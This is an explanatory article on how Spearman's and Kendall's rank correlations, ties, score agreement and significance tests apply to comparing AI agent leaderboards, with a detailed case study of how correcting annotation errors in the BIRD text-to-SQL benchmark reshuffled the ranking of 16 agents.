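# Leaderboard stability and rank correlation: testing whether a benchmark subset ranks agents like the full benchmark

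## How two rankings of agents are compared

An AI agent is a language model together with its scaffold, the software that lets it open files, run commands and search the web. The scaffold also manages the model's memory and retries after errors. The same model can score much higher in one scaffold than in another, so Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of an agent as a test of the model and scaffold together. Leaderboards list each combination as a separate entry.

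An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a grader that decides whether the agent succeeded. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of 89 jobs at the computer's command line. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported problems from popular Python projects, and a fix counts if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. The results form a table with one row for each of n agents and one column for each of m tasks. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, writes Xᵢⱼ for the share of attempts in which agent i solved task j. With a single attempt this is 0 or 1; with five attempts per task, as on Terminal-Bench, it can be 0.6. The average of a row is the agent's pass rate:

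yᵢ = (1/m) Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ

A leaderboard ranks agents by pass rate. When each agent gets one attempt per task, solving one more task raises its pass rate by 100/m percentage points, where m is the number of tasks. That is 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2 points on a benchmark of 50 tasks.

### Fewer tasks, or repaired ones

Running every agent on every task is expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public project that runs agents on nine benchmarks, cost roughly $40,000, and Ndzomga points out that this covered at most two scaffolds per benchmark and one run of each agent. The median run on HAL's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified costs $163. The most expensive run on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistance questions, cost $2,829 before any savings from caching. Computing time is also a constraint during training. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple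 Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) describe a researcher who would like to test every saved version of a model on dozens of benchmarks but cannot spare the computing time. So people run only k of the m tasks and hope that the agents come out in the same order.

The other reason to rank agents a second time is that graders make mistakes. Some reject good work. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, where the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After repairs the score was 95%, though Anthropic had also switched to a less restrictive scaffold, so the repairs do not account for the whole rise. Other graders accept bad work. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a SWE-bench task about database passwords whose tests tried only text passwords, so 25 faulty patches passed that would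 have failed on a number. Sometimes the grader never runs. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a general-purpose agent that trailed a purpose-built scaffold by 13 points on part of an airline customer-service benchmark. Only about half of the agent's conversations had ended in a way that triggered grading, and the leaderboard had recorded the rest as failures. Grading the rest closed the overall gap with no new runs.

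These two motives lead to two different comparisons. A subset comparison measures the ranking on k tasks against the reference ranking on all m tasks. It keeps the verdicts on the k tasks unchanged and leaves out the table's other columns. The two rankings share the data from those k tasks, so some agreement is built in, and it reaches 1 when k equals m.

A correction comparison sets the original verdicts against repaired ones, with the corrected set as the reference. All or nearly all the tasks remain, but some verdicts change, and they may change more often for some agents than for others. The new verdicts can come from regrading existing work or from new runs. Yu and colleagues applied stronger tests to patches that agents had already written, so only the grading changed. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, ran 19 agents on both Terminal-Bench 2.0 and its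 repaired successor, version 2.1. Agents' results vary between runs, so a difference between those two rankings reflects both the repairs and chance.

### Spearman's ρ

Both comparisons end with two lists of ranks for the same n agents, and the usual summary of their agreement is Spearman's ρ. It is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, computed on ranks instead of scores. If agent i has rank rᵢ in one list and sᵢ in the other, and r̄ and s̄ are the mean ranks, then

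ρ = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

A rank correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Papers often also report a p-value, which is the probability of a correlation at least as far from zero as the one observed if the rankings were unrelated.

When no agents tie, there is a shortcut. Each list then contains the numbers 1 to n exactly once, so both sums under the root equal n(n² − 1)/12. Write d for the difference between an agent's two ranks. Expanding Σd² and substituting gives

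ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For example, five agents might rank 1 to 5 on the full benchmark. On a subset, the first two swap places, and so do the last two.

| Agent | Rank on full set | Rank on subset | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, and n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

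The shortcut can also be used in reverse, to work out Σd² from a published ρ. Buchanan and colleagues report ρ = 0.958 for the 19 agents on the two versions of Terminal-Bench. With n = 19, that corresponds to a Σd² of about 48, which is what twelve agents moving two places each would produce. The largest move was three places. A ρ this high still allows a fair amount of reordering among neighbouring agents.

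### Kendall's τ

Kendall's τ starts from pairs of agents. For each pair, ask whether the two rankings agree on which agent is better. Let C be the number of pairs on which they agree and D the number on which they disagree. Without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Five agents make ten pairs. In the example above, the two rankings put eight pairs in the same order and two pairs (A and B, D and E) in opposite orders, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

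This coefficient has a plain reading that ρ lacks: (τ + 1)/2 is the share of pairs in the right order. Here it is 0.8, or eight pairs in ten. (That this equals ρ is an accident of having five agents. With ten agents and the same two swaps, ρ is 0.976 and the share of correctly ordered pairs is 0.956.)

The same two rankings give a ρ of 0.8 and a τ of 0.6. The coefficients are on different scales, so a ρ from one paper can't be compared directly with a τ from another, and there is no exact conversion between them. Suppose instead that agent C jumps to first place and pushes A and B down one each, while D and E stay put. Two pairs are again in the wrong order, so τ is still 0.6, but the squared differences are now 1, 1 and 4, so ρ drops to 0.7. Because ρ squares the differences, one long move lowers it more than several short ones, while τ counts only the pairs that flip.

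Whether τ or ρ is stricter depends on the kind of ranking error. Ndzomga calls τ the stricter test because it counts pairwise errors rather than squared rank displacements, and adds that ρ tends to be higher for the same agreement. However, agent C's large change in rank lowered ρ and left τ unchanged.

 

Values of τ and ρ are easy to misread when compared directly. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) compares the rankings of the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified before and after a correction of the verdicts and reports τ = 0.51. Part of the gap between this figure and the 0.958 from Terminal-Bench comes from the choice of coefficient, since for normally distributed scores a τ of 0.51 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.7. The rest of the gap is real, and much of it is related to how closely the agents are bunched.

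### Ties

Tied agents each get the average of the places they occupy, called a mid-rank. Two agents tied for third and fourth place both get 3.5. With ties, the ranks are no longer the numbers 1 to n, so the shortcut formula doesn't hold and ρ has to be calculated with the full Pearson formula.

Yu and colleagues' table for SWE-bench Verified lists two agents as third and fourth even though they have the same original score.

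| Agent | Original score (%) | Mid-rank | Score with stronger tests (%) | New rank among the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE | 78.8 | 1 | 62.2 | 3 |
| live-SWE-agent | 77.4 | 2 | 65.4 | 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 3.5 | 61.2 | 4 |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8 | 3.5 | 63.8 | 2 |

If the tied pair keeps its listed order, the shortcut formula gives a ρ of 0. If the pair is listed the other way round, which the scores justify equally well, ρ is 0.4. Mid-ranks give 0.21 with the Pearson formula and 0.25 with the shortcut, and the 0.25 is wrong. Using only four agents exaggerates the problem, but ties are common at the top of real leaderboards. Among the 30 agents that Dong and colleagues studied, only 18 of the 29 neighbouring pairs had any gap between them.

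For Kendall's coefficient the remedy is a variant called τ-b. A tied pair counts as neither agreement nor disagreement, and the denominator shrinks to match:

τ-b = (C − D) / √( (n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂) )

Here n₀ is the number of all pairs, n₁ the number tied in the first ranking and n₂ the number tied in the second. The four agents make six pairs, one of which is tied in the original ranking. The rankings agree on three of the remaining five and disagree on two, so τ-b = 1/√(5 × 6) = 0.18. The unadjusted version, τ-a, divides by all six pairs and gives 0.17. If a ranking has ties, τ-a is below 1 even when the ranking is compared with itself. For the original order of these four agents it is 5/6, while τ-b is 1. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, use τ-b for this reason when they rank language models, and it is the default in SciPy, a standard Python library for statistics.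 With ties, though, (τ + 1)/2 only approximates the share of pairs in the right order. In this case it gives 59%, while the actual share is 60% of the untied pairs.

### Gaps between scores

Turning scores into ranks discards the distances between the scores. Consider four agents on a benchmark of 500 tasks, and three different corrections of the benchmark's verdicts.

| | Original (%) | Close pair swaps (%) | Distant pair swaps (%) | All fall (%) |
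|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 70.0 | 70.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Agent Q | 50.0 | 49.8 | 70.0 | 36.0 |
| Agent R | 49.8 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 29.8 |
| Agent S | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| ρ with original | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| τ with original | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Average change in points | | 0.1 | 10 | 16 |

Both corrections give the same ρ and the same τ. In the first, Q loses one task and R gains one, but Q's original lead was too small to show that it was better than R. In the second, P loses a hundred tasks and Q gains a hundred, which overturns the benchmark's main finding.

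Real leaderboards contain many pairs like Q and R. On SWE-bench Verified, Dong and colleagues found that neighbouring agents were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, which is one or two tasks out of 500. Correcting the grading reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that were not tied. Removing the same share of each agent's passes at random also reversed about 8. The scores were so close that any change of this size would have reordered many neighbours, so a low correlation coefficient among such agents is weak evidence that the original grading favoured the wrong ones.

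Conversely, a high coefficient can be falsely reassuring when the agents differ widely in ability. If five much weaker agents join agents A to E and finish in places 6 to 10 on both the full set and the subset, the subset still misorders the original five in the same way and ranks the wrong agent first. But ρ rises from 0.8 to 0.976 and τ from 0.6 to 0.91, because most pairs are now easy to order. Both coefficients also treat a swap at the top like a swap at the bottom, although other coefficients give the top more weight.

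### Agreement on scores

The last column of the table shows another limit, which is that ρ does not register a fall in scores if no agent overtakes another. Every agent in that column loses between 10 and 20 points, and ρ stays at 1. In its measure of ranking reliability, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) does not count it as error when a condition raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount. Such a shift would count as error for a claim about the score itself.

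Agents' order can change when their scores shift by different amounts. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a correction lowered four agents' pass rates by 24.0 to 33.6 points, and the differences were large enough to change which of them formed the leading group.

Score agreement therefore needs its own measure. One is the mean absolute error, the average distance in points between the two scores of each agent. Another is R², which compares the squared errors of a prediction with those of a crude guess that gives every agent the average score:

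R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here ŷᵢ is the full-set score predicted from the subset, and ȳ is the average score of all agents. R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and negative when guessing ȳ for every agent would have been more accurate. Ndzomga computed both R² and ρ for subsets of eight agent benchmarks. Across several ways of splitting the agents into one group for choosing tasks and another for testing, the best ρ stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, while the best R² ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, R² fell below zero for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, but ρ remained above 0.90.

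High rank correlations are so easy to get that they do little to distinguish good subsets from mediocre ones. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) covers 70 text, image and agent benchmarks. Averaged over four ways of choosing the subset, including random sampling, ρ was 0.930 with a fifth of the items and 0.969 with half. The study therefore uses mean absolute error as its main measure. Bowyer and colleagues report both score errors and rank correlations.

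The kind of agreement that matters depends on how the benchmark is used. Ndzomga argues that most practical uses, such as picking a model or a scaffold, need only the order. That is fair when the agents' scores are clearly separated, but the order alone doesn't help anyone who wants to quote a pass rate or know how far ahead the leader is. The repairs to Terminal-Bench left the broad order in place (ρ = 0.958), yet individual scores moved by up to 12 points, and the two weakest agents lost accuracy while most of the others gained. Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 rose over 7 points more than the general trend and climbed three places.

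## The BIRD text-to-SQL leaderboard before and after its answers were corrected

The repairs to Terminal-Bench barely changed the order of its agents, but correcting BIRD, a benchmark of questions about databases, had a much larger effect. Among 16 agents, the rankings before and after the correction correlate at only ρ = 0.32. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) concluded that errors in the benchmark had made its public leaderboard unreliable.

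BIRD tests whether an agent can turn a question in English into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark, which has 95 databases and 12,751 questions, each with a reference query written by people. Many questions come with a line of "external knowledge", a hint about what a term or code in the database means. Researchers can download 1,534 of the questions and their answers as a development set, but the test set is hidden.

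### Execution accuracy

BIRD's main score is execution accuracy. The grader runs the agent's query and the reference query on the same database and compares what they return. If V̂ⱼ is the agent's result on question j and Vⱼ is the reference result, then

EX = (1/m) Σⱼ 1(V̂ⱼ = Vⱼ)

where 1(·) is 1 if the results match and 0 if they don't. The official script compares the results as sets of rows, according to *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026), so the order of the rows and any repeated rows make no difference.

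Scoring a query by matching its results accepts any correct phrasing, but also a wrong query that happens to return the right data on this particular database. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) studied result matching as a training reward and found an average false-positive rate of 32.8%.

The opposite mistake happens when the reference query is wrong and a correct answer gets no credit. One BIRD question asks what percentage of the cards without power in a card-game database are in French. The extended version of Jin and colleagues' paper reports that 14,892 of the 31,053 such cards have a French translation, so the answer is about 48%. But the reference query counts each card once for every language it appears in, and returns about 13%. In another question, about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, the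 error starts in the hint, which equates those grades with K-12 and so includes kindergarten.

Two annotators independently wrote a query for each BIRD question, and experts settled any disagreement between the results. This safeguard doesn't catch the error when both annotators misread the same column.

### The audit

Jin and colleagues first measured how common such errors are in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection of 500 development questions, two of them duplicates. They built a reviewing agent on OpenAI's o3 model that could run its own test queries on the databases. It flagged 274 of the 498 distinct questions. Two authors independently assessed each flag, all four discussed the disagreements, and they confirmed 228. They then looked for the same mistakes elsewhere in each database and added errors that SQL experts from the company Arcwise had reported in 2024. This brought the total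 to 263 questions, or 52.8% of the 498.

Spider 2.0-Snow is a newer benchmark with much longer queries. Only 121 of its 547 questions have public reference queries, and the same procedure found errors in 76 of those 121 (62.8%).

These rates count any defect in the question, the hint or the query. In BIRD, the most common cause was a misunderstanding of the data or its layout (152 of the 263 questions), and 78 questions were ambiguous. Not every defect changes whether an agent's answer is marked correct, since agents may well read a vague question the way the annotator did. We therefore can't tell from the 53% error rate how wrong the ranking is.

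### Correcting 100 questions

Jin and colleagues drew 100 of the 1,534 development questions at random and corrected the 48 in which they found errors. They changed the reference query in 41, the question in 19, the hint in 17, the data itself in six and the description of a database column in one.

Question 985 needed several of these changes. It asks which driver in the French Grand Prix had the slowest time on the third lap. The database holds many years of that race, and the question doesn't specify the year or whether to return the driver's name or ID. The reference query also sorts lap times as text, which puts an eleven-minute lap before a two-minute one. The corrected question covers all years and asks for the ID, and the corrected query converts the times to numbers. The original data contained no lap to expose the sorting mistake, so the authors inserted a fictitious driver with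 a lap of 11:00.365.

On questions like this one, the corrected set therefore changes the text the agents read as well as the answer key, and the agents have to write new queries.

### How the 16 agents moved

Jin and colleagues then ran all 16 open-source agents from the BIRD leaderboard that they could reproduce on both versions of the 100 questions. The last column of the table below comes from a more limited correction, in which people corrected only the reference queries, leaving the questions and hints unchanged. Tied agents share the better rank.

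| Agent | Original score (%) | Rank | Corrected score (%) | Rank | Rank with only queries repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73 | 1 | 71 | 7 | 13 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71 | 2 | 69 | 11 | 7 |
| CSC-SQL | 67 | 3 | 74 | 6 | 10 |
| GSR | 66 | 4 | 68 | 13 | 3 |
| Alpha-SQL | 65 | 5 | 78 | 3 | 2 |
| GenaSQL | 64 | 6 | 81 | 1 | 3 |
| CHESS | 62 | 7 | 81 | 1 | 1 |
| E-SQL | 62 | 7 | 70 | 8 | 3 |
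| OmniSQL | 60 | 9 | 69 | 11 | 7 |
| RSL-SQL | 60 | 9 | 76 | 4 | 7 |
| DTS-SQL | 60 | 9 | 56 | 15 | 15 |
| TA-SQL | 59 | 12 | 70 | 8 | 6 |
| DIN-SQL | 59 | 12 | 70 | 8 | 10 |
| MAC-SQL | 58 | 14 | 75 | 5 | 10 |
| DAIL-SQL | 56 | 15 | 68 | 13 | 14 |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56 | 15 | 52 | 16 | 15 |

Relative changes in score ranged from −7% (SFT CodeS-15B, down 4 points) to +31% (CHESS, up 19 points). CHESS rose from 7th to joint 1st, while the former leader, Contextual-SQL, dropped to 7th. MAC-SQL climbed nine places, and OpenSearch-SQL and GSR each fell nine. GSR fell even though its score rose two points, because most of the others gained far more.

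On average, 16.4 of an agent's answers were regraded from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. About a quarter of the verdicts changed, and the average score rose by roughly eight points.

The rankings changed partly because ten of the 16 agents started between 56% and 62%, where a few questions can move an agent several places. The corrections also seem to have favoured agents that don't rely on a model fine-tuned for SQL. These twelve agents gained 10 points on average, while the other four (CSC-SQL, OmniSQL, DTS-SQL and SFT CodeS-15B) gained 2.

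A plausible reason is that fine-tuned models learn to reproduce the annotators' habits. In two questions, the annotators had left out DISTINCT, the keyword that makes a query count each item only once. SFT CodeS-15B also left it out and lost a point on each question when the reference answers were corrected, while CHESS gained a point on each. Zhu and Choi likewise attribute repeated mistakes in trained models to errors in the training data. With only four fine-tuned agents, two of them built on fairly small models, the difference could also reflect the strength of the models.

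### The two correlations

| | Original subset and full set | Original and corrected subset |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 against 1,534 | The same 100, with 48 corrected |
| Annotations | Original in both | Original against corrected |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| p-value | 3.26e-5 | 0.23 |

The correction covers only 100 of the 1,534 questions. A change in the agents' ranking on those 100 would be weak evidence about the leaderboard if their original ranking on the subset had little relation to their ranking on the full set. The correlation of 0.85 between those two rankings makes that unlikely. Jin and colleagues take it as confirmation that the subset preserves the agents' relative performance, and they take the drop to 0.32 after the correction as evidence that annotation errors substantially affect the ranking. They warn that the leaderboard can mislead both researchers and anyone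 choosing an agent to deploy.

The contrast between the 0.85 and 0.32 correlations is somewhat stronger than it looks. The 0.85 compares rankings from largely different questions, so chance differences between the questions lower it, whereas the rankings behind the 0.32 share all their questions, which should have raised it. In the published scores, 42 of the 109 pairs of agents that are untied on both versions of the subset change order.

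However, the 0.85 correlation shows only that the uncorrected subset ranks agents much like the uncorrected full set. Jin and colleagues also corrected Mini-Dev, but they re-ran the agents only on the sample of 100. Extending the result to the other 1,434 questions therefore assumes that repairs there would affect the same agents in the same way. Random sampling makes this assumption reasonable, but 48 corrected questions and 16 agents are few, and a p-value of 0.23 does not establish that the two rankings are unrelated.

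The leaderboard scores also come from somewhat different systems, because the study ran several agents on substitute models for reasons of budget or access. MAC-SQL and DIN-SQL, for example, ran on GPT-4o instead of GPT-4. The comparison uses the leaderboard's development scores, whereas BIRD's site, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, listed agents in July 2024 by their scores on the hidden test set, which outsiders cannot audit.

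### One run per agent

Jin and colleagues write that the two versions of the subset differ only in the corrections. That is true of the questions, but the agents' behaviour probably differed too. The paper mentions no repeated runs or averaging, and every score is a whole number out of 100, as a single run would produce.

The breakdown for CHESS suggests that its answers varied between runs. CHESS went from wrong to right on 12 questions where only the reference query was corrected. Only 11 of its 12 original queries match the corrected references, so it presumably wrote a different query for the remaining question in the second run. The changes listed for corrected questions also show 26 gains and 4 losses, a net gain of 22, but its score rose by 19. CHESS must have lost the other three points on other questions, either by chance or because edits to a database affected them.

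A second run on the uncorrected subset would have shown how much the order changes without any correction. Without that run, we can't tell how much of the drop from perfect agreement to 0.32 is noise. Noise is unlikely to explain most of the drop, since CHESS and GenaSQL gained 19 and 17 points, but it could easily explain many of the smaller moves in the middle of the table.

### Which correction to use

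The authors also compared the ranking on the fully corrected subset with rankings from three more limited corrections.

| Limited correction | ρ with the fully corrected ranking |
|---|---|
| Everything except the edits to the data | 0.95 |
| Reference queries only, repaired by the reviewing agent | 0.73 |
| Reference queries only, repaired by people | 0.59 |

Editing the data made little difference to the ranking. Jin and colleagues suggest that the gap between 0.73 and 0.59 comes from what each repair assumes about the question. The reviewing agent wrote its queries as if the question and hint had already been fixed, which brings them closer to the full correction, while people wrote queries that fit the uncorrected text.

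The published scores suggest that the rewritten questions did not cause the reshuffle. When people repaired only the queries, leaving the questions and hints unchanged, the resulting ranking correlated with the original at about 0.39. With the reviewing agent's repairs, the correlation was about 0.34. Both are close to the 0.32 for the full correction.

The 0.59 makes it hard to settle on a single true ranking, though. The same experts produced both sets of repairs, yet GSR comes 3rd under one and 13th under the other. One version tests how well agents cope with flawed questions, and the other tests how well they answer clear ones. CHESS comes first in all four corrected rankings, so its rise is the most secure individual finding in the study.

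### Earlier and later corrections of BIRD

BIRD's maintainers had been fixing errors since 2023. That September they released a cleaner development set, on which GPT-4's score rose from 46.35% to 49.15% and ChatGPT's from 37.22% to 42.24%. The gap narrowed, but GPT-4 stayed ahead.

Wretblad, Gordh Riseby and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL*, found defects in 52 of 106 questions about one financial database, and in 15% to 45% of the questions in small samples from four others. They also re-ranked four systems in a single evaluation. MAC-SQL led narrowly on the original questions, but after they corrected the reference queries it tied for last, behind GPT-3.5 with no special prompting. In the later study, MAC-SQL was among the systems that gained most. That study ran it on GPT-4o instead of GPT-3.5 and used questions from all the development databases,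 so the effect of a correction on an agent evidently depends on the model and the questions.

BIRD (2025) released its broadest official revision, a new development set, on 6 November. Five PhD researchers led the review, helped by engineers and master's students, and the team thanked Arcwise and others for suggestions. The team rewrote questions, hints and queries. It noted that some ambiguity is inherent in natural language and said it would add a setting in which agents can ask for clarification. The release came two months before Jin and colleagues' paper, so it was not a response to that paper.

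The team released the new set with scores for 16 models on both the revised development questions and the hidden test. The two rankings correlate at about 0.93. The table has no scores on the old questions, so we can't tell from it whether the revision changed the order.

Many errors survived the revision. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random questions from the older development set by hand and judged 68 of the reference annotations wrong, 47 of which were unchanged in the November release. They also built an automatic detector that combines the answers of several language models, and used it to estimate an error rate of about 37% for the whole development set. The earlier estimates they list range from 6.9% to 50.1%, partly because auditors define errors differently.

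Zhou and colleagues simulated the effect of a 37% error rate on the leaderboard's development scores, rather than correcting the answers. They could not reliably separate the top system from the next 20, and two systems needed a gap of at least 5.09 points to be distinguished at the 95% level. Top systems on BIRD are typically 1 to 3 points apart.

They also infer from rank correlations that the hidden test set may contain similar errors. Agreement between development and test rankings is weak evidence for that, since better systems would tend to do well on both sets even if the test answers were all correct.

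Jin and colleagues released their corrected Mini-Dev in two versions, one with corrected questions, hints and queries, and one with only the queries corrected. Zhu and Choi used both to test a model they had trained on 2,500 verified examples. It beat the strongest earlier open-source system by 5.6 points on the fully corrected version and by 8.4 points on the version with only the queries corrected, so the size of its lead depended on which version was used.

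Researchers have been slow to adopt the corrected sets because scores on them would not be comparable with earlier work. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, from June 2026, still reports results on the old development set for this reason.

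## What p-values and intervals say when only 16 agents are ranked

Jin and colleagues report p-values of 3.26e-5 for the 0.85 correlation on BIRD and 0.23 for the 0.32 correlation. Both come from testing the hypothesis that the two rankings are unrelated. That is rarely what people want to know about a benchmark, and with 16 agents the test leaves much uncertain.

### The permutation test

If two rankings are unrelated, every order of the agents in the second is equally likely, whatever their order in the first. A permutation test therefore holds one ranking fixed, repeatedly shuffles the other, and recomputes ρ each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which ρ is at least as far from zero as the observed value.

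Five agents have only 5! = 120 possible orders, so one can check every shuffle. In the earlier example of agents A to E, ρ was 0.8. One order gives ρ = 1, four orders swap a single pair of neighbours and give 0.9, and three orders swap two separate pairs of neighbours and give 0.8. So 8 of the 120 orders, or 6.7%, give a ρ of at least 0.8. Another 8 give −0.8 or lower. Papers usually report the two-sided p-value, which counts both ends and is 16/120 = 0.13 here.

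With five agents, a subset that puts eight of the ten pairs in the right order is only weak evidence that the rankings are related. Even ρ = 0.9 has a p-value of 10/120 = 0.083. Only perfect agreement, at 2/120 = 0.017, falls below the usual 5% threshold. With four agents, no result does, because perfect agreement has a p-value of 2/24 = 0.083.

Sixteen agents can be ranked in about 21 trillion orders, so software usually samples thousands of them at random. This also works with ties, because tied ranks are shuffled along with the others. For rankings without ties, Savicky's R package *Spearman's Rank Correlation Test* provides the exact distribution for up to 22 agents.

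### The t approximation and the smallest significant ρ

Most software takes a shortcut. It converts ρ into

t = ρ √( (n − 2) / (1 − ρ²) )

and looks up t in Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For the corrected BIRD subset, t = 0.32 × √(14/0.8976) = 1.26, which gives p = 0.23, as published. For ρ = 0.85, t is about 6.0 and p is about 3 in 100,000.

The shortcut works well for 16 agents but badly for five. At n = 5 and ρ = 0.9, it gives p = 0.037 instead of the exact 0.083, which would lead a researcher to wrongly report a significant result at the 0.05 level. SciPy's manual suggests a permutation test for small samples.

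The table below lists the smallest ρ that is significant at the two-sided 5% level. The exact values come from the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*. Ramsey (1989) notes in *Critical Values for Spearman's Rank Order Correlation* that introductory textbooks contained inaccurate tables, so older tables need some care.

| Agents (n) | Smallest significant ρ | Same threshold from the t approximation |
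|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| 6 | 0.886 | 0.811 |
| 8 | 0.738 | 0.707 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.632 |
| 12 | 0.587 | 0.576 |
| 16 | 0.503 | 0.497 |
| 20 | 0.447 | 0.444 |
| 30 | 0.362 | 0.361 |
| 40 | 0.313 | 0.312 |
| 50 | 0.279 | 0.279 |

With 50 agents, a ρ of 0.28 is significant, but a subset that reproduced the full ranking this poorly would be useless for choosing an agent. When n is large, significance is therefore almost no evidence that a subset is good enough.

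### Confidence intervals

Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, remark that testing for a correlation of zero may not always be interesting and that a confidence interval may be more informative. A 95% interval gives the range of true correlations consistent with the data, where the true correlation is the one in the large population of agents from which the n agents are sampled.

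The method goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher. Sampling errors in a correlation are lopsided near 1, because the estimate cannot go any higher. Fisher's transformation stretches that end of the scale:

z = ½ ln( (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) )

On the new scale the errors are roughly normal. For an ordinary Pearson correlation their variance is about 1/(n − 3). Ranks are noisier when the correlation is strong, and Bonett and Wright propose (1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3) for Spearman's ρ. The interval on the z scale is therefore

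z ± 1.96 √( (1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3) )

and the formula ρ = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1) turns its two ends back into correlations. For the two BIRD results, with n = 16:

| | Original and corrected subset | Original subset and full set |
|---|---|---|
| Observed ρ | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| z | 0.332 | 1.256 |
| Standard error of z | 0.284 | 0.324 |
| Interval for z | −0.226 to 0.889 | 0.622 to 1.890 |
| 95% interval for ρ | −0.22 to 0.71 | 0.55 to 0.96 |

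Bonett and Wright checked the formula on 20,000 simulated samples for each combination of ρ and n. The intervals contained the true value in 94.0% to 95.8% of samples. With an older variance formula, 1.06/(n − 3), that share fell as low as 89.5% for strong correlations. The second decimal of the limits given here means little, because the smallest simulated samples had 20 members, slightly more than BIRD's 16 agents, and the simulations assume that the scores would follow a joint normal distribution after some order-preserving rescaling.

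Narrow confidence intervals require many agents. Bonett and Wright calculate that a 95% interval with a total width of 0.2 requires 27 agents when ρ is 0.9, 72 when it is 0.8 and 246 when it is 0.5. By comparison, Jin and colleagues counted 100 entries on the entire BIRD leaderboard as of October 2025.

### How often 16 agents would reveal a real correlation

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when a correlation exists. Suppose the true correlation between the original and corrected rankings were 0.5. With 16 agents, the observed ρ has to reach 0.503 to be significant, so the test would miss the correlation in about half of all samples.

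By the same normal approximation, the power with 16 agents is about 20% for a true ρ of 0.3 and about 84% for 0.7. *Table of sample sizes required for tests*, from the Cambridge psychology research unit MRC CBU, gives a rule of thumb that power is at least 80% with a sample size of 8/r², where r is the true correlation. This works out to 32 agents for a correlation of 0.5 and 78 for 0.32. The rule is for Pearson correlations, and rank correlations need slightly larger samples.

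### Reading the two BIRD results again

A p-value of 0.23 doesn't show that the corrected ranking is unrelated to the old one. The interval of −0.22 to 0.71 includes zero, but it also includes 0.5 and 0.7, and correlations that high would mean the old leaderboard was still informative. Jin and colleagues fairly describe the correlation for these 16 agents as weak rather than absent.

The upper end of the same interval is much more informative. If the true correlation were 0.9, a sample of 16 agents would produce a ρ of 0.32 or lower less than 0.1% of the time. If it were 0.8, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Taken at face value, the data are therefore evidence against the close agreement between rankings that leaderboard users rely on. This conclusion requires the correlation to be significantly different from a high value, but not from zero.

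The tiny p-value for the correlation of 0.85 rejects only the hypothesis that the subset's ranking is unrelated to the full set's, which no one expected to be true. The lower limit of the interval matters more, because the subset must rank agents closely enough to stand in for the full set, and a lower limit of 0.55 leaves room for a fairly loose match.

### Comparing two correlations

Showing that the correction made a significant difference requires a test of the difference between the two correlations. It isn't enough that 0.85 is significant and 0.32 is not. With 16 agents, a ρ of 0.51 is significant and a ρ of 0.49 is not, even though they are nearly equal.

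The calculation is simple when the correlations come from separate groups of agents, and there is a second group for BIRD. In *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL*, Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored 14 language models on the original and a corrected version of all 1,534 development questions. Three models first checked the reference queries, then experts reviewed the 341 on which the models disagreed and corrected 259 of them. The published scores for writing SQL give a ρ of about 0.78 between the two versions, compared with 0.32 for Jin and colleagues' agents.

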